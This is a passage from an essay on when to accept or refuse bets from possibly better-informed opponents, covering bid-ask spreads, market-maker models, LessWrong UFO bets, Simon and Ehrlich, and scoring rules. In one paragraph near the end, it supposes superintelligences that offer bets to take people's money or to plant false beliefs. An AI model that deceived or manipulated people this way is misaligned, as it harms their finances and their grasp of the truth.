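With p at 0.8 and w at 0.2, this comes to 0.76 if r is 1 (an ignorant Ben would certainly have made the offer) and 0.53 if r is 0.1. If he asks her to bet *against* E instead, an informed Ben makes the offer only when E is true, so her probability of E rises to 0.83 if r is 1 and 0.93 if r is 0.1.

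These figures give Alice's bid-ask spread. If r is 1, she should pay at most 76 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on E, and she should sell one for no less than 83 cents. If r is 0.1, she shouldn't bet at any price between 53 and 93 cents. Her belief before any offer is 80% in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from her suspicion of Ben.

The formula is simpler in odds. An offer to let her bet on E divides her odds by 1 + w/((1 − w)r), and an offer to let her bet against E multiplies them by the same number. With w at 0.2 and r at 0.1, that number is 3.5, so her odds of 4 to 1 fall to 1.14 to 1 after the first offer or rise to 14 to 1 after the second. The table shows how her prices change as she grows more suspicious.

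| Chance that Ben knows (w) | Most she should pay if r = 1 | Least she should accept if r = 1 | Most she should pay if r = 0.1 | Least she should accept if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79¢ | 81¢ | 72¢ | 86¢ |
| 20% | 76¢ | 83¢ | 53¢ | 93¢ |
| 50% | 67¢ | 89¢ | 27¢ | 98¢ |
| 90% | 29¢ | 98¢ | 4¢ | 99.7¢ |

Ben's original offer was $100 at even odds, which is equivalent to a 50-cent ticket. If an ignorant person would certainly have made that offer, Alice should refuse only if she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that he knows. If only one ignorant person in ten would have made it, that threshold falls to 23%. At w = 20% and r = 0.1, the bet is still worth taking, but her expected gain falls from $60 to about $7.

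With r fixed, refusing at *every* price makes sense only when w is close to 1. If r is 1, Alice should turn down a one-cent ticket only if she is more than 99.7% sure that Ben knew. The possibility that he knows something is therefore a reason to ask for better odds, and anyone who rejects all odds for that reason is claiming to be nearly certain that he knows.

That conclusion depends on r, though, and r can be very small. Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, imagines a stranger who approaches you the day before an election that you consider a toss-up. He offers to pay you $20 if the first candidate wins in return for $10 if the second one does. Rischel then raises your stake to $10,000 at the same odds. A stranger might propose the small bet for fun, but the large one suggests that he has information. Say w is 5%, and an ignorant stranger would propose the small bet half the time and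 the large one 1% of the time. Your probability of winning falls to 47% after the small offer and to 14% after the large one. Both bets break even at 33%, so you should accept the small one and refuse the large one.

Researchers who work with imprecise probability instead represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions. The lowest probability the set gives an event is the person's buying price for a bet on it, and the highest is the selling price. *Imprecise Probability I* proposes that the gap between these prices measures how adversarial the situation is. Alice's spread fits that proposal even though she has a single probability, since it would almost vanish if a coin toss chose her side of the bet.

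### How a dealer can trade with insiders

A dealer in shares can't refuse to trade the way someone offered a bet can. The dealer has to quote prices to anybody who turns up, including customers who know more. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out what those prices must be. Their dealer, the specialist of the title, is risk-neutral, pays no costs and faces enough competition that average profit is zero. Anonymous customers arrive one at a time, and each may buy one share, sell one share or leave. Some are insiders, and the rest are liquidity traders, who buy or sell for personal reasons such as losing a job or saving for retirement.

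The dealer sets the ask price, at which customers can buy, equal to what the dealer will think the share is worth once a customer has chosen to buy it. The bid price, at which customers can sell, is what the dealer will think it is worth once a customer has chosen to sell, so the dealer regrets neither trade. Alice made the same calculation with her ticket. Suppose the dealer handles tickets that pay $1 with probability 80%, that 20% of customers know the outcome, and that the others are equally likely to buy or sell. Then r is 1/2, the ask price is 85.7 cents and the bid price is 72.7 cents.

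If the dealer offered 1,000 such tickets, each to a different customer, it would sell about 400 to ignorant customers, who overpay by 5.7 cents each, and gain about $23. It would sell about 160 to insiders, who buy only winning tickets and underpay by 14.3 cents each, and lose about $23. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an earlier description of the same business, in which a market maker's gains from customers who need to trade have to cover its losses to customers who trade on information, and a wider spread increases the gains and reduces the losses.

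Glosten and Milgrom found that the spread generally widens when there are more insiders, when insiders are better informed, or when liquidity traders are more sensitive to price. With enough insiders, the market shuts down. In the ticket example, suppose ignorant customers won't pay more than 83 cents. At 83 cents, the dealer would make $12 from them and lose $27 to the insiders. At any higher price only insiders would buy, so the dealer can't break even below $1 a ticket. A market that closes this way tends to stay closed, because the insiders' knowledge would have reached everyone else through trading. It reopens when the insiders leave or the information comes out another way.

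The dealer in this model needs the liquidity traders. Glosten and Milgrom point out that if everyone valued shares in the same way, the no-trade theorem would apply and the spread would be wide enough to prevent all trade. They also allow that their "insiders" may have no secrets and just be unusually skilled at interpreting public information. A taker can treat a professional forecaster as a possible insider of this kind, with w as the chance that the forecaster's judgement is better by enough to matter.

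A spread needn't be symmetric. Glosten and Milgrom give the example of an unlikely takeover that insiders would hear about early. Heavy buying would then be more informative than heavy selling, so the dealer would add more to the ask price than he took off the bid price. According to Morris, the economist Hyun Song Shin found a similar result in a model of British horse racing, where spreads are larger for bets on unlikely winners. Suppose 2% of bettors know the result and the rest back each horse in proportion to its chances. A bookmaker then has to charge 51 cents for a $1 ticket on a horse with a 50% chance, a 2% markup. For a horse with a 5% chance, he has to charge 6.9 cents, a 38% markup. Few people without information back a long shot, so a bet on one deserves more suspicion.

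### Publishing a spread instead of a probability

Anyone who states a probability and invites bets on either side is in the dealer's position. Leamer (1986), in *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective Probabilities*, called de Finetti's single-price method unfair to the person who sets the price, and he didn't expect scientists to be forthcoming under it. He proposed that scientists who publish reports also publish a bid price and an ask price for lottery tickets on interesting events whose outcomes could later be verified, such as whether interest rates will rise. A journal would hold the stakes, and subscribers could trade at those prices until the scientist withdrew them.

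In Leamer's scheme, progress in a field would show up as a shrinking gap between the best buying and selling prices. He called the scheme half-baked. At first, rich subscribers rather than informed ones could set the prices. He suggested that journals might avoid this problem, and the law on lotteries, by issuing a currency called "smarts".

He also quoted prices for a bet on whether any journal listed in the 1980 Social Science Citation Index would adopt his scheme by 1990. For each dollar of the prize, he would buy at a thousandth of a cent and sell at 2 cents. The buying price commits him to almost nothing. The selling price is more informative, but he had a good reason to set it well above his real belief, since a journal editor could have bought tickets from him and then adopted the scheme. Morris credits Leamer with the general point that people who choose their own betting prices have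 strategic reasons to quote different prices for buying and selling, even if they would be willing to bet either way at some single price.

### When both sides have evidence

In the dealer's market, only the customers have private information. In the model in Morris's 1997 paper, both people have some, and they also start from different priors. Suppose Alice is considering a bet on an on-time release and Ben is considering the other side. Each gets a private hint, a number s between 0 and 1 that multiplies the odds of an on-time release by s/(1 − s). A hint of 0.5 changes nothing, 0.75 triples the odds, and 0.25 cuts them to a third. Each knows the other's prior and how the hints work. A third party sets the betting odds, so neither learns anything from them, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

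Suppose Alice's prior is 75%, Ben's is 25%, and the odds are even. Without any hints they would always bet, and each would expect to make $50 on a $100 stake. With hints, each accepts only if their own hint is neutral or better for their side. If Alice's hint is neutral, her odds of winning are 3 to 1 before she considers Ben's decision. But she wins or loses money only if Ben accepts, and he accepts only if his hint is 0.5 or lower. Such hints are three times as common when the release will be late, so her odds given that he accepts are 1 to 1, and she breaks even. With any worse hint she should refuse. Both accept only 3 times in 16, or about 19% of the time, although their priors are 50 points apart.

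Morris shows that in this example, Alice and Ben won't bet at any odds unless the odds in Alice's prior are more than four times the odds in Ben's. The ratio is nine for priors of 75% and 25%, but about 3.4 for 65% and 35%. Two people with the closer priors would therefore never bet, even though without hints each would have expected to make $30 on the same $100.

The four is the product of two factors of two, one for each bettor. Suppose Alice accepts whenever her hint is at least some minimum. When Ben learns that she has accepted, he infers that her hint was probably better than the minimum. With hints of this kind, her acceptance is always at least twice as strong a piece of evidence as her minimum hint would be. The same is true of what she learns from his acceptance. If both have their minimum hints and just break even, each is treating the other's evidence as at least twice as strong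 as it is. Their priors therefore have to be far enough apart to offset both factors.

The number depends on how strong the hints are, and in this example they can make a person almost certain. If no hint could do more than double or halve a person's odds, Alice at 75% and Ben at 25% would accept an even bet every time. Her worst possible hint would leave her at 60%, and she would learn nothing from Ben's acceptance because he always accepts. So it's reasonable to refuse a bet against a person with a fairly similar view if either of you might have seen something decisive, but much less so when you both know that all the evidence is weak.

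Morris's model also changes the earlier conclusion about refusing at every price. If the priors stay at 75% and 25% and Alice's hint is a slightly discouraging 0.28, she puts an on-time release at 54% on her own evidence. According to Morris's equations, she should still turn down a $1 ticket on it, even at a price of one cent. A careful Ben would sell at that price only if his own hint made him almost sure that the ticket was worthless. As the price falls, his willingness to sell becomes stronger evidence against the ticket, which here cancels the whole benefit of the lower price. In the formula for one-sided suspicion, r would shrink along with the price.

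So a person can rationally refuse all odds without being almost certain beforehand that the other side knows the outcome. But this holds only if the opponent is himself careful about when he accepts. Morris finds that as Ben's prior moves towards certainty that the release will be late, Alice learns less and less from his acceptance, and in the limit she can rely on her own evidence alone. A generous offer from somebody who has argued the same position for years is usually not a sign that he has private information.

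### When better odds make a bet worse

In Morris's main example, a person who accepts a bet at some odds also accepts it at any better odds. He shows that this stops being true when there are only a few possible hints. Suppose Alice's prior for an on-time release is 5/6 and Ben's is 1/2. Each gets either good or bad news about the release, and the news is right two times out of three. Alice gets bad news, which lowers her probability to 5/7, or 71%. What she should do with a $1 ticket depends on its price in a strange way:

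| Price of the ticket | When Ben will sell | What the ticket is worth to Alice, given that he sells | Should she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70¢ | Whatever his news | 71¢ | Yes |
| 60¢ | Only if his news is bad | 56¢ | No |
| 50¢ | Only if his news is bad | 56¢ | Yes |

At 70 cents, Ben sells even after good news, because good news only raises his estimate to 67%. Alice therefore learns nothing from his willingness to sell. Below 67 cents, he sells only if he has had bad news, so the value of the ticket to her drops at once by 15 cents. She then gains by buying only if the price is under 56 cents.

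Morris proves that for any finite set of possible hints, some pair of priors produces this pattern. To rule it out, he has to assume that the hints vary smoothly, but private evidence often doesn't. An employee, for example, has either seen the launch date or hasn't. So somebody who accepts a bet at one price and turns it down at a better one may be reasoning correctly, although it will look like bad faith to an onlooker.

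### Betting against UFOs

A series of bets on the forum LessWrong shows how people deal with this suspicion in practice. In June 2023 an anonymous user called RatsWrongAboutUAP offered to bet that some UFO sightings would turn out to have an extraordinary cause, such as aliens or time travel. He would pay his stake upfront, and the takers would pay him a large multiple of that stake if the forum came to think within five years that such a cause was likely. He reported paying $4,864 in total to nine people. According to a commenter on *Yet More UFO Betting*, several early takers got 50:1, while later ones had to accept worse terms. One of the later takers, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, put up $150,000 against $1,000.

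The offer ought to have made takers suspicious, because nobody knew who had made it and a former intelligence official had recently claimed that the US government was hiding alien craft. If that were true, some people would know and could make easy money from sceptics. One respondent was willing to risk $20,000 at 50:1, but only if the offerer had no non-public information about UFOs, and he asked the offerer to state clearly whether they had any. He was trying to reduce w to zero by agreement instead of asking for better odds to cover it.

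Most of the others could safely ignore the question. One respondent who was happy with 50:1 gave his probability of an extraordinary cause as about 1 in 20,000, and a bet at 50:1 breaks even at about 1 in 50. He should refuse only if the offer were at least some 400 times as likely to appear in a world with alien craft as in a world without them. That is implausible, because UFO enthusiasts are common even in a world without alien craft. But a person who started at 1 in 1,000 and accepted Yudkowsky's 150:1 would have a much smaller margin, since the bet would be a bad one if the offer were only about seven times as likely in a world with alien craft.

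The following year, another user offered a similar bet at 50:1 in *Another UFO Bet*. Charlie Steiner, who had taken one of the 2023 bets, had seen no new evidence since then, so he asked whether anything in particular had changed the offerer's mind. The offerer said that he had only done more research and become more convinced. Steiner tried to talk him out of the bet, failed, and then took it, with $50,000 of his own against the offerer's $1,000. Asking was an easy way to estimate w. It works best when the offerer is honest, though a dishonest one would still have to come up with an answer.

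The offer in *Yet More UFO Betting* got a worse reception. It came from a user with no record of paying out, and one commenter suspected the user was fishing for information. Other objections were unrelated to what the offerer might know. Taking the 75:1 terms would have meant putting $75,000 into escrow for three years to win $1,000, when the same money would have earned over $9,000 in a bank account at 4% interest.

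At odds this long, ordinary costs can be larger than the probability in dispute. A sceptic who offered a 99% bet of his own in *Intelligence Officials Say U.S. Has Retrieved Craft* later explained that he had reached 99% after allowing for various costs and risks. He considered those far larger than his chance of losing, which he put at under 1%.

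## How can the terms of a bet be tilted, and how can an offer be made fair?

Some people who considered the UFO bets worried that the offerer might have secret knowledge, but an offerer can have an edge without it. He can choose the question, the wording and the judge, and sometimes he can influence the outcome.

### Choosing the question

Suppose Alice publishes forecasts for ten AI events and gives each a 70% chance. Her forecasts are too high as often as too low, and her errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To be careful, she pays at most 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens. If someone sells her a 60-cent ticket on a randomly chosen event, she makes 10 cents on average.

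Now suppose Ben knows the true chances and sells her a ticket on the question where she is most overconfident. The largest of ten such errors averages about 15 points, so the ticket is worth about 55 cents and she loses 5 cents on average. The numbers in the table are illustrative and assume her errors follow a normal curve.

| Questions Ben can choose from | Alice's average error on the one he picks | Her average result on a 60-cent ticket |
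|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | +10¢ |
| 2 | 6 points | +4¢ |
| 5 | 12 points | −2¢ |
| 10 | 15 points | −5¢ |
| 100 | 25 points | −15¢ |

If Ben is only as good a forecaster as Alice, with independent errors of the same size, he can't tell which question Alice got most wrong, so he picks the one where her forecast is furthest above his. The gap on that question averages 22 points, with her forecast 11 points too high on average and his 11 points too low. If they bet at a price halfway between their forecasts, each expects to make 11 cents, but on average neither makes anything.

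If Ben instead reads ten forecasters on one question and challenges the most confident, that person's error also averages 15 points, by the same arithmetic. Anyone singled out for a challenge should allow for this.

Alice can protect herself by offering to bet on all ten questions or on one drawn at random, which brings her average error back to zero. This doesn't help if she is too optimistic about AI in general, because then her errors are all in the same direction.

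### Choosing the wording and the data source

The resolution terms of a bet are the wording, data source, deadline and judge that decide who wins. Bets about AI often use benchmark scores because they look objective, but a score can depend heavily on how the tester runs the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. They came from different harnesses, meaning the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores also varied with the reasoning effort that the testers selected:

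| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose Alice had bet in August that Astra would score at least 80%. She would win at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter and lose at every setting with the Standard harness. An honest judge couldn't settle the bet by deciding which score is correct, because ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as answers to different questions and plans to publish both results.

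Naming press reports as the data source could have made things worse. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake. If Alice had bet that Astra would beat Sol by at least 60 points, she would have won on the press figures, which put the gap at 92 points, but lost on the like-for-like gap of 55 points.

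A benchmark can also change after people have bet on it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update released on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. By the count on the website systems-analysis.ru, the maintainers corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

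Suppose Ben had bet Alice that no model would solve 90% of Tier 4. For Ben to lose, a model would have needed 45 right answers on the original set but only 39 on the revised one. In the extreme case where graders rejected correct answers to all 19 faulty problems, even a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A bet on which model would come first was therefore safer than a bet on a score.

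Unclear terms don't automatically favor the person offering the bet. Suppose Alice thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the wording has a 20% chance of causing a dispute. If nobody foresaw the dispute and the judge is equally likely to rule either way, her chance of winning falls to 74%. If Ben foresaw it when he wrote the terms and will win any dispute, her chance falls to 64%. At even odds she should accept in both cases, but if she has to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she wins, she should accept only in the first.

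### Influencing the outcome

Moral hazard arises when a contract gives someone a reason to change the outcome the contract depends on. Suppose Ben works for an AI developer and bets Alice $100 at even odds that its next model will be late. Even if he tells her everything he knows, the bet may be bad for her because it gives him a reason to delay the launch.

Let m be the chance that Ben delays a release that would otherwise have been on time. Alice's chance of winning falls from 80% to 0.8 × (1 − m), so the bet is worth taking if m is below 37.5%. For a $100 bet, m is probably close to zero, since few employees would risk their jobs for $100, but it might not be for a $100,000 bet. Alice can therefore reasonably accept a small bet from Ben and refuse a large one at the same odds, even if she is sure that he has no inside information.

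If Ben bets that the release will be *on time*, he has a reason to meet the date, and people sometimes make bets like this to commit themselves to finishing something. But such a bet may harm other people. A manager with a large bet on a March release has a reason to cut short the model's safety testing.

### Simon and Ehrlich: when the other side chooses the terms

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to a bet about natural resources. Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarce, and Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. According to a *Wired* account quoted in *ECON*, a mailing-list post by Dunn (1997), the taker could choose any raw material and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that its price would fall by then.

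Simon excluded materials whose prices governments controlled. Vincent Geloso, an economist writing for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), explains that Simon wanted the bet to test what markets do. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, said they would accept "before other greedy people jump in". They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period.

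Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains how Simon and Ehrlich settled their bet. Ehrlich's side put $200 on each of five metals, and the payment for each depended on how much its price had changed after inflation. Copper fell by about 24%, for example, so they owed Simon $48 for it. All five prices fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. Even the payment rule had favored Ehrlich's side, because a price can't fall by more than 100%. They could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

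Simon won although he had let his opponents pick the metals and the dates. He may have had better judgement. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) reports that Ehrlich later said he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets drive commodity prices down. But Simon was probably lucky too. Our World in Data checked the same metals in each decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. Both had made claims about the long run, and the ten years that Ehrlich's side chose were too short to test either.

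Ehrlich later complained that he "got schnookered", because metal prices have little to do with environmental quality, but MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, notes that he had accepted the bet eagerly. His side picked the metals and could have picked grain or oil instead. Still, he has a point, because Simon had limited the choice to the prices of raw materials. Someone mainly worried about the climate or the loss of species couldn't have bet on either.

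Ehrlich had a freer choice of what to bet on in 1995. That May, according to The Scientist, Simon challenged environmentalists in a newspaper column to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". Three days later, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends getting worse over ten years. Their list included carbon dioxide levels, ocean fish catches, firewood supplies, AIDS deaths and the gap between rich and poor.

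Simon refused, telling the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he didn't offer to bet on physical conditions such as the ozone layer. According to Collins's *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, he later compared his position, in a 1997 interview, to predicting that athletes would do better at the next Olympics, and said his opponents wanted to bet on the track or the weather instead.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out what would have happened if Julian Simon had accepted. He would have won one of the 15 bets and lost 11, and the data on the other three were too uncertain to name a winner. Each bet was for $1,000, so by refusing he avoided a net loss of about $10,000.

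They also looked at the measures Simon said he would have preferred, including life expectancy, food supply and total fish consumption. He would have won on nearly all of these, and only skin cancer went against him. Average life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. The two lists are consistent, since the ocean catch per person fell while fish farming raised the amount of fish people ate.

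Writing a winning list didn't require secret information. Caplan usually holds it against people when they refuse to bet, but he defends this refusal in *Truth Serum*, a post on his blog Bet On It. He argues that anyone can offer terms too lopsided for a sensible opponent to accept, and that several of the trends are what you would expect if human progress continued. Wealthy people, for example, burn very little firewood. A bet on firewood can't distinguish Simon's view from Ehrlich's if both predict the same result.

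Simon had also claimed that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved.

Schneider quoted this claim in a 1996 letter to the American Physical Society's newsletter and objected that a declining ozone layer is surely a negative measure of environmental welfare. Legal Planet adds that clean air and a stable climate affect human welfare even though nobody buys or sells them. Simon was right to refuse the bets, but to do so he had to drop the word "every" from his claim.

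### One side sets the odds and the other picks the side

Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. In the betting version, Ben names a price for a $1 ticket and Alice decides whether to buy it from him or sell it to him. He can't tilt the odds towards his own side, because he doesn't know which side he will get.

But he may be able to guess whether she will buy or sell. Suppose he knows the release will be late and has read Alice's forecast of 80%. He names a price of 75 cents. She buys, expecting to make 5 cents, and loses 75. The method protects her better if he has to name his price before he knows her forecast, though even then he has an advantage. Suppose he thinks her forecast is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and she doesn't change it after seeing his price. His best price is 25 cents. She buys three times out of four and sells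 otherwise, so he makes 12.5 cents on average.

If Alice names the price and Ben picks the side, she is in the same position as the person betting on the covered coin. The person who is more likely to know the outcome should therefore set the odds. Tossing a coin to pick the side, as Tabarrok suggested for Silver, removes the advantage of choosing. It also makes the average gain zero for both people at any price, so neither has a financial reason to bet.

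### Changing who writes the terms and who judges

If Alice is sceptical of Ben's offer, he can let her write the terms, but this shifts the risk of a trap in the wording from her to him. Simon took on this risk in 1995, when he invited his opponents to name any trend. Alice and Ben can reduce it by having one of them write the question and the other pick a side, since a writer who doesn't know which side they will be on has little reason to slant the question. They could also each write half of the questions. If Simon and Ehrlich had done that, most of their wins would have cancelled out.

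A neutral judge removes the worry about a biased verdict, but the questions can still favor one side. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *Julian Simon* (2018), the 1995 offer to Simon left the verdict to scientists chosen by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. Simon objected to the questions, and honest judges would have ruled against him on most of them. Desrochers and his co-authors awarded 11 of the 15 bets to his opponents, even though they concluded that later events largely supported his optimism.

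Judges also need terms they can measure. The 1995 list included "fertile cropland", which isn't an indicator in the technical literature. Bettors can tell a judge to follow the spirit of the bet, which helps when somebody revises a benchmark halfway through. But they then have to predict how the judge will interpret it, which may give a taker who doesn't know the judge a new reason to refuse.

### Escrow and counter-offers

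With escrow, both bettors give their stakes to a third party at the start. Alice then doesn't have to worry that Ben won't pay, but her money is tied up, which was one objection to the 75:1 UFO bet. They can avoid most of this cost by investing the stakes and giving the proceeds to the winner. Escrow doesn't protect her if Ben knows more than she does or if the question is bad.

A counter-offer, such as a later deadline, a different benchmark or a smaller stake, can help her find out where Ben's edge lies. If he accepts several reasonable changes, he probably isn't relying on a trick in the wording. If he will bet only on one exact phrase, she should examine that phrase closely.

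Making a counter-offer also turns Alice into the offerer, and Ben will accept only if her terms suit him, so she should propose odds that she would still want after he said yes. Counter-offers can also fail. Simon named the measures he preferred without formally proposing a bet on them, and Ehrlich wouldn't drop the ones that Simon considered irrelevant.

### Scoring rules

Friends often settle on odds by splitting the difference between their probabilities, which rewards lying. In an example from *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, Artem thinks rain is 80% likely and Baani thinks it is 60% likely. They bet at 70%, so he risks $10 to win $4.29, and his expected gain is $1.43. If he waits for her number and then claims to believe 65%, they bet at 62.5%. He now risks $10 to win $6, and his expected gain rises to $2.80.

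The Even Odds algorithm removes this incentive by using the Brier score, a penalty that de Finetti adopted because it needs no bookie. Both people announce a probability, and whoever gets the larger penalty pays the other the difference, multiplied by a maximum stake. With a maximum of $10, if Artem announces the probability he believes, he wins $1.20 if it rains and pays $2.80 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 40 cents. If he claims 65% instead, that falls to 18 cents.

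He can still cheat by announcing 65% and then suggesting that they multiply the small stakes by ten, which would raise his expected gain to $1.75. They can prevent this by agreeing on the maximum stake before either names a probability and not changing it afterwards.

Even Odds doesn't protect Alice from someone who knows more, because on average it pays whoever is closer to the truth. Suppose the maximum payment is $100 and Alice announces an 80% chance that the release will be on time. If Ben knows it will be late, he announces 0% and she pays him $64. Alice has good reason to announce her real probability if she bets, but she may be right to refuse the bet.

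A third party can remove that reason by paying for forecasts. Suppose a sponsor pays Alice $100 minus $100 times her Brier penalty. If she believes the probability is 80% and reports that, she expects to receive $84. Ben isn't involved, so what he knows doesn't matter, and Alice can't lose her own money.

However, the sponsor must not gain from the forecaster's mistakes, because a sponsor who keeps the money the forecaster fails to earn has a reason to choose questions she will get wrong. The sponsor can avoid this by setting aside the full $100 in advance and giving whatever is left to charity. Moral hazard remains, since an employee who can delay a release could put its probability at 0%, delay it and collect the full $100.

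The incentive to be honest is also weak. If Alice believes 80% but announces 95%, her expected payment falls by only $2.25. A pundit who gains more than that from sounding confident will still exaggerate.

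## What does a refusal commit the refuser to, and what does it tell others?

Suppose Ben works for the AI developer and offers to bet Alice $100 at even odds that the release will be late. She refuses because he may know something she doesn't. The next day a journalist asks for her forecast, and she repeats that there is an 80% chance of an on-time release. Her refusal may have been sensible, but she can't consistently give that reason for it and keep her forecast at 80%.

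### Bet or update

Users of the forum LessWrong call the principle behind this "bet or update". LessWrong's page on betting says a person should generally either accept a proposed bet or change their beliefs until the bet is no longer profitable. The user who proposed the rule wanted it to replace the older idea, which goes back to de Finetti, that rational people should offer to take either side of a bet at their own odds. Anyone who did that with the covered coin would lose every time. The new rule doesn't require anyone to offer bets, and applies only when someone else offers one that looks good at your stated probability.

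Ben's offer breaks even at 50%. If Alice turns it down only because of what he may know, she must now think an on-time release is at most 50% likely. She doesn't have to adopt his opinion, which she may not know. But her honest answer to the journalist would be something like "I said 80% on Monday. Then somebody who works there offered to bet against me, and now I'd say 40%."

A commenter on Econlib (2021) made three or four bets with his brother as a young teenager, always when he was completely sure of being right, and lost them all. For less than $10, he learned that when his brother was willing to bet, his brother was probably right. If he turned down the next bet for that reason, he would also have to accept that his own answer was probably wrong.

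In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles. Corbyn bet on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill, which used odds posted by the British weather service. By Hanson's account, he won 80% of his roughly 25 bets a month over six months, and William Hill adjusted its odds because of its losses. The weather service wouldn't make even a token bet with him and still didn't take him seriously.

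The service had a good reason not to bet, since Corbyn could pick whichever of its odds looked most wrong. But if it thought he could find its mistakes, it should have looked for them too. It didn't have to accept his theory of weather cycles, because he could find mispriced odds even if the theory was wrong.

### When no one has made an offer

Alice can sometimes refuse a bet because of what Ben may know without changing her own probability. She could do so in the five reports example, where Ben's acceptance *would* have been bad news but he hadn't accepted yet.

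The same is true of a pundit who won't promise to bet with all comers. Like the person in the room full of meteorologists, he expects that the people who rush to accept will be the ones who know better. He has nothing to update on, because no particular person has offered him a bet. But if a stranger then makes him a firm offer at good odds, he does have something to update on, and he has to take the bet, lower his stated probability or give a reason for refusing that has nothing to do with the event.

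### Reasons that leave the forecast alone

Alice may refuse because she suspects that Ben has hidden a trap in the wording that would make her lose even if the model came out on time. At even odds, the trap has to be more than 37.5% likely to justify a refusal, the same threshold as for a deliberate delay. She can still tell journalists that an on-time release is 80% likely, since she doubts only the contract. But she should be able to point to the words that worry her, and if Ben agrees to change them, she needs another reason to refuse.

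She may also doubt that Ben will pay, which LessWrong lists as a practical exception to the rule. This doubt justifies refusing only if she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that he won't pay. Even if Ben paid only half the time, her expected winnings would be $40 and her expected losses $20. If she had to risk $70 to win $30, a 42% chance that he won't pay would be enough.

"Bet or update" is right only if the update can be about anything that affects the bet. An onlooker who sees a refusal can't tell which belief has changed.

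### The million doors

The rule's author posted a stranger case as a comment on *Kelly Bet or Update?*. A pot of gold is behind one of a million doors. A host points to a door and asks whether you'd like to bet a dollar at even odds that the gold is behind it. You know that he took the door with the gold and two other doors at random, then chose one of those three at random.

Before he pointed, the chance that the gold was behind that door was one in a million. If the gold is there, the host had a 1/3 chance of pointing to it. If it isn't, he could have pointed to it only if it was one of the two random doors, which has a chance of about 2 in a million, and he then picked it from the three. By Bayes' rule, the probability of gold is

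(1/1,000,000 × 1/3) / (1/1,000,000 × 1/3 + 2/1,000,000 × 1/3) = 1/3.

The chance has gone up by a factor of more than 300,000, but you should still refuse, because you would lose 33 cents on average.

Suppose it has never crossed Alice's mind that two AI developers might merge, and Ben offers her even odds that they will. She may refuse the bet but now think a merger is much more likely, just because Ben thought the question was worth asking.

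One reader objected that the host knows where the gold is, so if he offers only bets he expects to win, the chance of beating him drops to nearly zero. The objection is correct, so the example needs a host who would have offered the bet whichever of the three doors was picked.

But the million-door example doesn't help Alice keep her 80%. The bet on the gold was terrible before the host pointed, so the rule didn't require any update. If a bet already looks good at your stated probability, a higher probability only makes it look better, so anyone who refuses such a bet because of what the offerer may know about the event must have lowered their probability.

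### Offers that aim to mislead

Eigil Rischel, who imagined the stranger with the election bet, also invented a case in which you should neither bet nor update. Two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, can predict the election and your reaction to any offer, and you don't know which of them is talking to you. Omega mainly wants your money, so it offers bets you will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants you to believe something false, so it offers bets you will refuse but that will push your beliefs the wrong way.

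If your policy is to accept, the offer probably came from Omega and you'll lose, but if your policy is to refuse and update, the offer probably came from Omicron and you'll be misled. So you do neither, and as Rischel notes, you end up believing the bet is probably very good but not wanting to take it. A commenter replied that this never comes up, because good enough predictors would know you would do neither and wouldn't bother to approach you.

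Humans can act like Omicron too. A company might publicly offer to bet on its own product to get publicity for its confidence. Rischel warns that if you fully adopt somebody's odds whenever they offer you a five-cent bet, you will be very easy to fool. How far Alice moves toward Ben's odds should depend on how much Ben would lose if he were wrong.

Bookmakers often let well-informed bettors stake small amounts and then move their odds. The writer Gwern explained in a comment on Rischel's post that bookmakers worry about losing money to these bettors but also want to learn from them. Alice could similarly accept $10 of Ben's $100 bet and lower her public forecast.

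### How much should you bet?

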